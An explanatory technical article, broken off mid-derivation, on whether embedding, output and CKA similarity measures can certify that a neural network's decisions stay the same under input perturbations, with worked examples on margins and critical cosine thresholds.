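# Whether activation or output distance can certify neural network behaviour under perturbation

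## What do the distances measure, and what would count as certifying behaviour?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input list holds a picture's pixel values and the output list holds a score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog". The network's decision is the class with the highest score. Small changes to the picture can change that decision, including changes too faint for a person to see. Engineers therefore often test a network by changing an input slightly and measuring how far the network's internal numbers or outputs move. A small distance is evidence that the network still behaves as it did. Whether it is proof depends on which numbers the engineers compared, which changed inputs they tried, and how the rest of the network responds to a small difference.

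### Where one can take a distance

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes networks as built from two kinds of operation. An affine function multiplies its inputs by constants and adds constants. An activation function then transforms the result nonlinearly. For example, the popular rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The book's smallest example applies a ReLU to 2x + 1, which gives the network max(0, 2x + 1). Practical networks arrange many such operations in layers. A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it computes for a given input.

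We can divide a network into an encoder and a head. The encoder turns the input into an embedding, an activation vector that summarizes the input, and the head turns the embedding into a decision. Many systems already come in these two parts. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies two encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2. The companies trained them on hundreds of millions of images, and other people attach heads to them to sort photographs or estimate depth. Encoders of this type often scale every embedding to length 1, so that only its direction carries information.

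One can compare the original run with the perturbed run at a hidden layer (any layer between input and output), at the embedding, at the class scores, or at the probabilities. A classifier usually gets the probabilities from the scores through the softmax function, which replaces each score s by exp(s) and divides by the total. With two classes, scores of 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog" become probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. With a language model, one can compare the text it generates. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call measures on activations representational and measures on outputs functional. They divide outputs into soft predictions, which are the scores or probabilities, and the hard prediction, which is the chosen class. Their survey covers comparisons of different networks on the same inputs. Comparing one network with itself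 on two inputs is simpler in one respect, because the coordinates already match without being rotated or reordered.

If two inputs to the same deterministic network produce exactly the same activation at a layer through which all the information passes, every later activation is the same too, and so is the decision. A small but nonzero distance does not guarantee the same decision without further facts about the later layers. Inputs with distant activations can also lead to the same decision, as when photographs of two quite different cats produce distant embeddings but the same answer.

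The size of a measured change depends on the measure used as well as on where it is taken. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two output measures for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, when it is given corrupted text. The first is text distance, a normalised count of the edits needed to turn the text generated from the clean input into the text generated from the corrupted input. The second is negative log-likelihood, which rises as the model assigns a lower probability to the text. Replacing 30% of the tokens (the word fragments that a language model takes as input) and replacing 30% of the words produced nearly the same text distance, 0.577 and 0.569, but negative log-likelihoods of 8.57 and 7.38. With random character substitutions, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Increasing the corruption from 30% to 50% raised the text distance from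 0.883 to 0.932 but lowered the negative log-likelihood from 7.21 to 6.73. A claim that the output changed only a little is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure.

### Cosine, Euclidean distance and divergence

The Euclidean distance between vectors a and b is the length of the straight line between them:

‖a − b‖ = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

The cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle θ between them, which one obtains by multiplying matching coordinates, adding up, and dividing by the two lengths:

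cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the vectors. The vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25 = 0.96 and a Euclidean distance of 1.41. If b doubles to (8, 6), the cosine is still 0.96 but the Euclidean distance grows to 5.39. For raw activations, then, the same perturbation can be small by one measure and large by the other.

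For vectors of length 1 they cannot. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, gives the derivation, which takes two lines. Expanding the square gives

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2 (a · b)

and with ‖a‖ = ‖b‖ = 1 the first two terms add to 2 while a · b is the cosine itself, so

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

A cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, corresponds to an angle of 18.2 degrees and to a Euclidean distance of √0.1 = 0.316.

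| Cosine similarity | Cosine distance | Angle | Euclidean distance (unit vectors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.1° | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.2° | 0.316 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 25.8° | 0.447 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 60° | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 90° | 1.414 |
| −1 | 2 | 180° | 2.000 |

For embeddings on the unit sphere, cosine distance is half the square of Euclidean distance, so the same shift looks smaller on the cosine scale. A cosine distance of 0.05 corresponds to a Euclidean distance of 0.316, almost a third of the sphere's radius. Liu and colleagues prove a similar relationship for the robustness scores they build from the two distances. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean score is the square root of the cosine score, so they leave the Euclidean results out of their experiments as redundant.

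Euclidean distance obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route from a to b is never longer than a detour through c, but cosine distance does not, as Schubert points out. For example, take three unit vectors at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Each 30-degree step has a cosine distance of 0.134, which adds up to 0.268, yet the cosine distance from 0 to 60 degrees is 0.5. A proof that bounds the effect of two perturbations by adding up their separate effects therefore has to use the angle or the Euclidean distance and convert to a cosine at the end.

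No conversion can show whether a cosine similarity of 0.95 is high for a particular network. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) analysed linear models, whose embeddings they could solve for exactly. For some of these models the cosine similarities are not unique, and for others they depend on the regularization, a penalty added during training to keep the learned values small. They expect similar effects in deep networks, but their derivation covers only linear models.

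When the outputs are probabilities, people often use a divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from P to Q is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and swapping P and Q can change its value. The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes that asymmetry by averaging the Kullback-Leibler divergences of P and Q from their midpoint.

Generated text needs a further step because a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give two different answers. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw many answers to the original prompt and many to the perturbed one, then turn each answer into an embedding. They compute cosine similarities among the original answers, which show the ordinary variation, and then between the original and perturbed answers.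 Their effect size is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities. They estimate how often chance alone would produce one as large by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups. They note that a null result means the test found no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity, not that the two distributions of text are identical.

### Tested inputs and every allowed input

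Any claim about perturbed inputs needs a perturbation set, the exact collection of changed inputs that it covers. Much of the theory uses a ball around the original input x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The number ε is the radius of the ball. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, lists the usual ways to measure distance: the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates (ℓ₁), the Euclidean distance (ℓ₂), and the largest absolute change to any one coordinate (ℓ∞). For an input with only two coordinates, the ball is a diamond, a circle or a square respectively.

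A perturbation set can also come from an editing operation. Liu and colleagues write P(x, k) for the image produced by applying an operation P to an image x with setting k, such as JPEG compression with a quality factor. The set contains the images for all permitted values of k. Compression, fog, blur and brightness changes are natural perturbations, which occur without anyone trying to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone chooses from the set because it does damage, and the search for it is called an attack.

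Let d(x, x′) be the distance between the network's activations, or its outputs, on x and x′. A test shows that d(x, x′) was at most some threshold t for the tested inputs x₁, …, xₙ, whereas a guarantee shows that d(x, x′) ≤ t for every changed input x′ in the set. The worst distance in a test is only a lower limit on the worst distance in the set, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. Running every input in the set is rarely possible. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel rise one level, fall one level or stay the same gives about 3⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with 375 digits. When the setting k varies continuously, Liu and colleagues sample it at five equally spaced values per operation, having found that their score levels off at about that number. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

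### Robustness, verification and certification

Writers use "robustness", "verification" and "certification" loosely, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines them for classifiers. A classifier is robust at x with radius ε if its decision is the same for every input within distance ε of x, whether or not anyone can prove it. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the input and a value of ε, and either establishes robustness or returns "unknown"; some verifiers can also produce a counterexample. Certification takes only the network and the input, and returns a certified radius within which the decision cannot change. More broadly, a certificate is a computed statement that some property holds throughout a perturbation set. The property can be an unchanged decision or a bound on a distance. For example, the method in *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and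 colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the cosine similarity between embeddings.

Robustness and certifiability are independent, as Brau and colleagues stress. Heavy training on altered images can make a network very hard to fool without providing a way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a short formula gives its certified radius, though that radius may be tiny. For a classifier that decides by the sign of w · x + b, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the radius as |w · x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the radius is 20/5 = 4. This is the distance from x to the line where the decision flips, so no change to x shorter than 4 can alter the answer.

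In the example, a claimed radius of 3 would be sound, because the decision is constant that far out, but it would understate the true radius. A claimed radius of 5 would be unsound. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. A sound but incomplete verifier raises false alarms, failing to approve some networks that are robust. Li and colleagues also distinguish deterministic methods, which never approve a non-robust input, from probabilistic methods, which may do so with a small stated probability such as 0.1%. An estimate of the distance to the decision boundary belongs to neither group. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2022) mentions one such estimate, the CLEVER score, as an efficient way to measure robustness, but states that it is not a certificate.

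Proofs about decisions usually use the margin, the gap between the score of the chosen class and the score of its closest competitor. With scores of 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for "dog", the margin is 1.5. Li and colleagues treat verification as a search for the smallest margin of the correct class in the perturbation set. If that minimum is above zero, no input in the set can change the answer. An attack gives an upper bound on the minimum by finding an input with a small or negative margin, while an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound by proving that the margin cannot fall below some value. Randomized smoothing (averaging over noisy copies of the input), Lipschitz bounds (limits on how fast the output can change) and formal verifiers are different ways to get a bound that holds for the whole set.

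Researchers summarise a network's robustness over many inputs by reporting its certified robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that have a certificate at radius ε. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly and 700 of those 900 have a certificate at that radius, its certified robust accuracy is 70%. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust may be higher, because some robust inputs may lack a certificate.

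### Three gaps

A small measured distance establishes a claim about behaviour only if the distance is also small for the untested perturbations in the set, a small distance guarantees that the decision stays the same, and the unchanged decision is the intended one. Any of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

For example, a phone app might sort pet photographs into "cat" and "dog" using an encoder that produces unit-length embeddings. Someone photographs a cat, and the perturbation set is a ball around that photograph. The developers count a shift in the embedding as small if it is at most 0.316, which is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the original embedding.

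Suppose first that the app labels the photograph "cat", that every image in the ball still shows a cat, and that the nearest embedding the head would label "dog" is 0.5 away. Any shift below 0.5 then leaves the label as "cat", which is correct. The developers try a thousand altered copies and find no shift above 0.1. An image in the ball that they did not try may still move the embedding by 0.9 and change the label to "dog". The only mistake in this case is assuming that untested perturbations cause shifts as small as the tested ones did.

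Suppose the developers prove that no image in the ball moves the embedding by more than 0.316, but the nearest "dog" embedding is 0.1 away. Some image in the ball may move the embedding by 0.2 in that direction and change the decision, even though the distance certificate is correct. The same can happen with output probabilities. A move from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) changes the decision with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.0008, while a move from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.70, 0.30) has a divergence of 0.20, about 250 times as large, and does not change the decision.

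Finally, suppose both proofs succeed, so the embedding never moves by more than 0.316 and the nearest embedding with a different label is 0.5 away. The answer is then provably constant over the ball, but it may be the wrong answer, such as "dog", if the app misread the original photograph. Brau and colleagues point out that certificates in general establish only that a prediction is stable, so a network that is confidently wrong about an input stays wrong throughout its neighbourhood.

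The same step can also fail when the original answer is right but the ball is so large that some images in it no longer show a cat. The app should change its answer for those images, but provably will not. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found this failure in a real classifier of handwritten digits. Its certified robust accuracy was 87% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit to change what a human reader would see. On the images altered by hand, the network agreed with human labellers only 12% of the time.

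A better choice of perturbation set would help, but nobody can write down the ideal one. Albarghouthi observes that recognising a cat has no mathematical definition, so people verify narrower properties such as robustness. Ideally, a distance would always rank images with the same true label as closer than images with different labels, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

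## How well do distances predict behaviour on tested perturbations?

When engineers measure embedding distance and performance on the same altered inputs, larger distances usually go with worse performance. The relation is strong for averages over many inputs but much weaker for any single input, and it can change with the choice of measure.

### Photo edits and average accuracy

Liu and colleagues measured how far nine ordinary photo edits move the embeddings of four CLIP and two DINO v2 encoders. The edits were JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel), elastic distortion, and simulated defocus, fog, frost and glass blur. They ran each edit at five equally spaced settings, such as JPEG quality factors between 30 and 70. They chose five after testing only CLIP ViT-L/14 with JPEG compression, where the measurements levelled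 off by five equally spaced settings but needed about 20 when the settings were drawn at random.

They scored the embeddings in three ways. The cosine score is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two versions of an image. The Euclidean score is half the largest distance between the embeddings of any two versions. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the embeddings of all the versions. Each score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a less robust encoder.

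Liu and colleagues wanted a score to reach 1 when the embeddings are spread so evenly over the sphere that they add up to zero. The cosine and Euclidean scores don't do this. For example, three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, add up to zero, but the cosine between any two is −0.5, so the cosine score is 0.75 and the Euclidean score is √0.75 ≈ 0.87. DivergenceRadius is 1 whenever unit vectors add up to zero, because their average squared distance from any point c is then 1 + ‖c‖², so no ball with a radius below 1 can contain them all. The difference had little effect on the experiments, because none of the nine edits scattered the embeddings that widely.

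To connect the scores with behaviour, Liu and colleagues used two of the encoders to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With CLIP they used zero-shot classification, which picks the class whose name has the embedding closest to the image's. With DINO v2 they used a linear probe, a one-layer classifier trained on labelled images while the encoder stays fixed. Every edit lowered the average accuracy.

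| Edit | Points lost, CLIP ViT-L/14 (68.4% unedited) | Points lost, DINO v2 ViT-g/14 (86.6% unedited) |
|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Defocus | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The losses were larger on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes, where frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points. On both datasets, the edits that moved the embeddings furthest on average also tended to reduce accuracy the most. Across the nine edits, the correlation between average distance and average loss was between 0.89 and 0.94, where 1 would mean the points fall on a straight line. The rankings did not match exactly, since glass blur reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet more than defocus did, even though defocus gave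 the highest average DivergenceRadius.

Within each edit, accuracy also fell roughly linearly as the score rose. Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the images and used it to predict accuracy on the other half. They describe the mean squared error as low, but it is hard to judge without a baseline. If 90% of the images were right at every setting and the other 10% were wrong at every setting, predicting 0.9 for every image would give a mean squared error of 0.09 without using any distance.

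A distance threshold that works for one encoder may not suit another. Under JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINO v2 encoder of the same architecture and size. Under defocus, CLIP had the lower average, 0.108 compared with 0.146 for DINO v2. *CDAE* (2026), which compares sentence encoders on corrupted sentences, warns that raw cosines from different embedding spaces can mislead because some spaces are more spread out than others, so it adds a retrieval test. The test counts how often a corrupted sentence is still closer to its own original than to any other sentence in the collection.

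A small distance can result from a broken encoder. For example, an encoder that sends every image to the same point has a distance of zero for every edit but can't tell any two images apart. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 to bring the embeddings of compressed images closer to those of the originals. With only this objective, the average DivergenceRadius fell to 0.01 and zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. When they also trained the encoder to keep unedited images near their old embeddings, DivergenceRadius was 0.06 and accuracy was 67.99%.

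### From an average to a single image

Distance can correlate strongly with average accuracy across groups of inputs but only weakly with correctness on individual inputs. Suppose an engineer ranks 400 edited images by how far their embeddings moved, from least to most, and splits them into four groups of 100. The classifier gets 95, 90, 85 and 80 right in those groups, in that order. These accuracies fall on a straight line, so their correlation with group number is −1. Across the 400 individual images, the correlation between group number and a correct answer is only −0.17. The engineer can predict the accuracy of a new batch very well, but the best guess for any single image is "correct", whichever group it is in. That guess is wrong for 20 of the images that moved furthest and 5 of those that moved least.

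Liu and colleagues also grouped images this way in an experiment on depth estimation, where the network predicts how far away each pixel is. They sorted the images by score, split them into four equal groups and plotted the group means, which rose roughly in a line. The plot doesn't show the scatter within each group, which someone would need to see before relying on the distance for one photograph.

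Whether an image's label flips depends on its margin as well as on how far it moved, which explains the scatter. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that an edit can flip a label only if the margin was small compared with the change in the scores.

A tabular foundation model reads a set of labelled example rows and then predicts the label of a new row. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacks the examples and compares the new row's embedding with and without the attack, separating rows whose prediction flipped from rows whose prediction held. On the credit dataset, at the lowest attack level, the cosine similarity was 0.997 for flipped rows and 0.986 for the others, so the flipped rows had moved less. On the banknote dataset the flipped rows had moved further, with 0.507 against 0.585. Among the other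 datasets, the flipped rows moved less in some and further in others. A rule that accepted any cosine above 0.99 would accept the typical flipped row in the credit data. A threshold low enough to accept the typical banknote row that held would also accept typical flipped rows in the california data (0.843) and the covertype data (0.831).

### Corrupted text

For language models, which perturbation looks worse can depend on the output measure. Chan and colleagues corrupted 300 passages from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, in six ways and fed them to four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table gives the GPT-2 averages at a 30% corruption rate for the text distance and negative log-likelihood (the loss) introduced earlier.

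| Corruption at 30% | Text distance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.883 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.796 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.577 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.569 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.421 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.387 | 6.02 |

Random characters changed the generated text much more than random tokens did, but random tokens gave the higher loss. The order of synonyms and shuffling also reversed between the two measures. Over all six rows, the two rankings were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The reversal between characters and tokens depends on the corruption rate. At 5%, random characters were worse on both measures, with a text distance of 0.544 against 0.179 for random tokens and a loss of 6.10 against 4.81.

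Part of the reason may be that the loss is averaged per token. Random characters break words into many short fragments, which may be easier to predict, token by token, than a sequence of unrelated words. This could also explain why loss fell when character corruption rose from 30% to 50%. Chan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Text distance also varied widely between passages. With 5% of tokens shuffled, it averaged 0.111, with a standard deviation of 0.145. All six corruptions involved random choices, and a deliberate search for damaging tokens at the same positions did more harm.

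### Centered kernel alignment

To see what happened inside the models, Chan and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two whole sets of activations from 0 to 1. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), and it became one of the most popular measures of its kind. The common linear version has the following formula.

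1. Run n inputs through the network and write the activations at one layer as the rows of a table X, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Do the same for the perturbed inputs to get Y. With text, each row can be a token.
2. Subtract each column's average from that column, in both tables. This is the centering.
3. Multiply every pair of rows in X together (as a dot product) to get an n by n table K, which records how similar each input is to each other input. Do the same for Y to get L.
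4. Treat K and L as two long vectors and take the cosine between them.

In symbols, with ⟨K, L⟩ for the sum of the products of matching entries,

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

For example, a layer with one neuron might have activations of −1, 0 and 1 on three inputs before a perturbation, and −1, 1 and 0 after it. Both lists average zero, so they need no centring. The products of matching entries add up to 1, and each list has a sum of squares of 2, so CKA is 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.25. The perturbation swapped the activations of two inputs, which changed the pattern of similarities among the three.

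If the perturbed activations are 8, 10 and 12, centering gives −2, 0 and 2, which is the original list doubled, so CKA is exactly 1. Yet every activation moved by at least 9, and if the head answers "cat" below 5 and "dog" above it, all three decisions flipped. CKA ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling of the whole set, which is sensible for comparing two separately trained networks, because their coordinates have no common order or scale. But when one network is compared before and after a perturbation, the head stays the same, so these changes can alter the output. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to compare a language model's activations under different instructions, also warns that identical CKA values do not imply identical activations.

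CKA also responds weakly to small changes, for the same reason that cosine distance does. *AttnDiff* (2026) shows that if the table of similarities changes by a relative amount ε, CKA falls by at most 2ε². A 10% change in the table therefore lowers CKA by at most 0.02, and CKA may still be 0.98 after a shift that matters for an input with a small margin.

In GPT-2, CKA between clean and corrupted activations generally fell as the corruption rate rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and comparatively high for shuffling. Random tokens caused the highest loss at 30% corruption but not the lowest CKA. Chan and colleagues caution against reading much into this order, because a typo can turn one token into three, which moves every later token to a different row of the activation matrix. CKA compares the matrices row by row, even when matching rows no longer hold the same part of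 the sentence. Cutting both texts to 128 tokens makes the matrices the same size but doesn't realign them. Some of the fall under typos therefore comes from misalignment, but the scores don't show how much.

They also estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby activations vary. At higher corruption rates, character corruption and typos lowered it in GPT-2's early layers, while random tokens raised it. When they compared model families, a larger change in intrinsic dimension did not always come with a larger increase in loss. Under random token substitution at 30%, GPT-2's intrinsic dimension changed more than Qwen2.5's, but its loss rose by about 0.86 less.

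Distance-based scores can also disagree for image classifiers. *HOLE* (2025) used cosine distance to cluster a classifier's activations on clean and corrupted pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. One score, which checks whether different classes end up in the same cluster, stayed between 0.92 and 0.96 as corruption increased. Another, which checks whether each class stays together, fell from 0.87 to 0.37 under the strongest noise because the classes had split into many small clusters. Only the second score followed the loss of accuracy, so someone using just the first would have concluded that the corruption had little effect.

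### Changing CKA without changing the function

A low CKA can be as misleading as a high one. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when one copies a set of activations and slides some of the points in the copy along a fixed direction. Let S be the points that stay in place, ρ their share of the total, and D the effective number of dimensions in which the data vary. As the sliding distance grows, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

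ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖average of S‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) · √D

The limit does not depend on the direction of the shift, so CKA falls even if the next layer's weights are at right angles to the shift and nothing the network does later changes. The formula also applies when only one point moves. With 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 100 and a moved point of ordinary length, the limit is about 0.001, even though the other points do not move. In the paper's experiment, the outlier had to move far before CKA dropped, so this extreme case needs an unusually large activation.

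They then tried a more realistic case, using a network trained on CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear classifier to the last hidden layer and moved one class's activations away from the others without crossing any of the classifier's boundaries. CKA dropped quickly towards 0, while the same classifier still labelled more than 90% of both sets correctly.

In a further test, Davari and colleagues retrained the network to keep its outputs while pushing CKA between its own layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they raised the similarity between all layers, and 85.4% after they lowered it. It was also 85.5% when they made the grid of CKA values form a picture of a Christmas tree. Similar accuracy is weaker evidence of unchanged behaviour than identical decisions would be, since networks with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.5% could in principle disagree on as many as 28.6%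 of images. But the training penalised changes in the outputs, so a disagreement that large is unlikely. Davari and colleagues note that many applications may never meet these transformations, and they recommend using several measures together.

The number and choice of coordinates can also distort CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that when the activations have many more coordinates than there are inputs, standard CKA approaches 1 even for unrelated data. For two tables of independent random numbers with 100 inputs and 900 coordinates, the expected score is about 900/(900 + 100) = 0.9. This bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, where each input is multiplied by itself and the result is always positive. Debiased versions of CKA correct for it. CKA can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions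 beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating coordinates can push it towards zero.

### Similar activations, different predictions

Several recent tests check directly whether similarity measures track network behaviour. They mostly compare different networks on the same inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about one network under perturbation. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) ran 24 existing measures, along with its own, on ReSi, a benchmark covering 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Ten training runs of the same architecture give 45 pairs of networks, which the benchmark ranks by similarity. It then checks the ranking against differences in accuracy or in output probabilities. The paper calls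 the performance of similarity measures "very task-dependent", so a measure's success on one task is a poor reason to trust it on another.

Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, compared image classifiers trained against attacks of increasing strength. On ImageNet, as the models became more robust, their activations just before the final layer became more alike on CKA and three other measures, but pairs of models chose the same class for a smaller share of images. For ordinary images, the rise in similarity largely disappeared on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

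Klabunde and colleagues checked whether the most robust models had less similar activations on the images where their predictions differed. By three of the four measures, the activations were more similar on those images. The fourth measure, which compares each image's ten nearest neighbours, was lower for those images, but by less than one neighbour. The researchers then replaced each model's final layer, or head, with a new one trained on the same activations. The new heads were less accurate but agreed with each other more often, which suggests that the original heads caused most of the disagreement.

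*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that if two representations carry the same information about the input, they are equally useful for every task whose answer depends only on the input. The converse is false, because two representations can discard different irrelevant details and still support the same task. The paper's definition of equal usefulness assumes heads that extract all the available information, and it states that arbitrary heads need not give identical predictions. In the example with three inputs, moving the activations from −1, 0 and 1 to 8, 10 and 12 loses no information, so an engineer could train a new head that restores every answer. But the current head's threshold is still 5, so it labels all three inputs "dog".

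## How close must two activations be to guarantee the same decision?

A perturbed activation is certain to give the same decision as the original if the distance between them is less than the distance from the original to the nearest decision boundary, where the top two answers tie. An engineer can calculate the exact distance to that boundary when only a simple head follows the activation. This distance varies between inputs, so a shift that is safe for one photograph can be too large for another.

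If the class score for "cat" exceeds the score for "dog" by 1.5, as in the earlier example, "cat" stays ahead as long as each score changes by less than 0.75. The decision also stays the same for any pair of scores less than 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06 from the original in Euclidean distance, because the nearest tie lowers "cat" by 0.75 and raises "dog" by 0.75.

### The critical cosine

Many systems make a decision by comparing an embedding with a list of candidate vectors. For example, a system built on CLIP can caption a photograph by computing one embedding for the photograph and one for each candidate caption, all of length 1, and picking the caption with the highest cosine similarity. Xia and colleagues' method proves a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the original and perturbed embeddings. They worked out how high that limit must be to guarantee that the system picks the same caption.

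Let z be the photograph's embedding, t_y the winning caption's embedding and t_k a rival caption's embedding. Let a_y and a_k be the photograph's similarities to the winning and rival captions, and let ρ be the similarity between the two captions.

1. The winner beats the rival when z · t_y is larger than z · t_k. If d = t_y − t_k, this is the same as z · d > 0.
2. The ties, where z · d = 0, form a flat boundary through the origin at right angles to d.
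3. If φ is the angle between z and this boundary, sin φ = (z · d)/‖d‖. The top of the fraction is a_y − a_k. The squared length of d is 1 + 1 − 2ρ, or 2(1 − ρ).
4. A perturbed embedding less than φ away from z cannot have reached the boundary. The critical cosine is therefore cos φ, which equals √(1 − sin² φ):

γ = √( 1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

If the cosine between the original and perturbed embeddings is above γ, the rival cannot score higher than the winner. No lower threshold would guarantee this, because at any cosine below γ some unit vector would put the rival ahead. The encoder may never produce that vector for an allowed input, so a photograph that fails this test may still be robust.

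Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.28 to the winning caption and 0.24 to a rival, and the captions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other. Then

γ = √(1 − 0.04²/0.4) = √0.996 = 0.998

which corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees. A cosine of 0.95 allows a shift of 18.2 degrees, five times as far. In the worst direction, a shift of that size would put the rival ahead by 0.16. Knowing that the cosine is at least 0.95 therefore guarantees nothing about this photograph's caption.

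The required cosine changes quickly with the margin. The table keeps the similarity between the two captions at 0.8.

| Margin (a_y − a_k) | Critical cosine | Largest safe angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.9° |
| 0.04 | 0.998 | 3.6° |
| 0.10 | 0.987 | 9.1° |
| 0.20 | 0.949 | 18.4° |
| 0.40 | 0.775 | 39.2° |

A cosine of 0.95 is just enough for a margin of 0.20 and much too low for a margin of 0.01. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the critical cosine approaches 1, so no single threshold below 1 is safe for every possible photograph. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 would reject many harmless changes to photographs with large margins, and it would still be too low for a photograph with a margin of 0.001. The engineer therefore has to calculate a separate threshold for each input. This adds little computation, because the head already computes the similarities to the captions, and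 the similarities between captions need computing only once.

The calculation has to cover every rival because the runner-up does not always have the nearest boundary. Suppose the runner-up scores 0.24 and is almost a paraphrase of the winner, with a similarity of ρ = 0.98. Its boundary with the winner is then 11.5 degrees away. A third caption scores only 0.20, but its similarity to the winner is 0.2, and its boundary is 3.6 degrees away. A shift in the photograph's embedding changes its similarities to two near-identical captions by almost the same amount, so only a large shift can reverse their order. Xia and colleagues therefore use the highest critical cosine among the rivals.

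Margins made a large difference in Xia and colleagues' experiments. With the same CLIP encoder and noise setting, and with image changes of Euclidean length up to 0.25, they certified the correct class for 79.0% of ImageNet photographs but the correct top caption for only 4.4% of photographs from MS COCO, a collection of captioned images. The caption task was already harder before certification, with 56.1% accuracy compared with 95.9% on the ImageNet test, which used 50 classes and a trained head. But they also found much smaller margins on COCO, where many captions overlap in meaning and the best wrong caption is often close to the right one.

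### Adding angles

Sometimes an engineer needs to know only how far the similarity to one target could fall. Let α be the angle between the original embedding and the target, and let Δ be the largest angle by which a perturbation can move the embedding. The new angle to the target is at least α − Δ and at most α + Δ. If a = cos α and c = cos Δ, the new similarity s therefore satisfies

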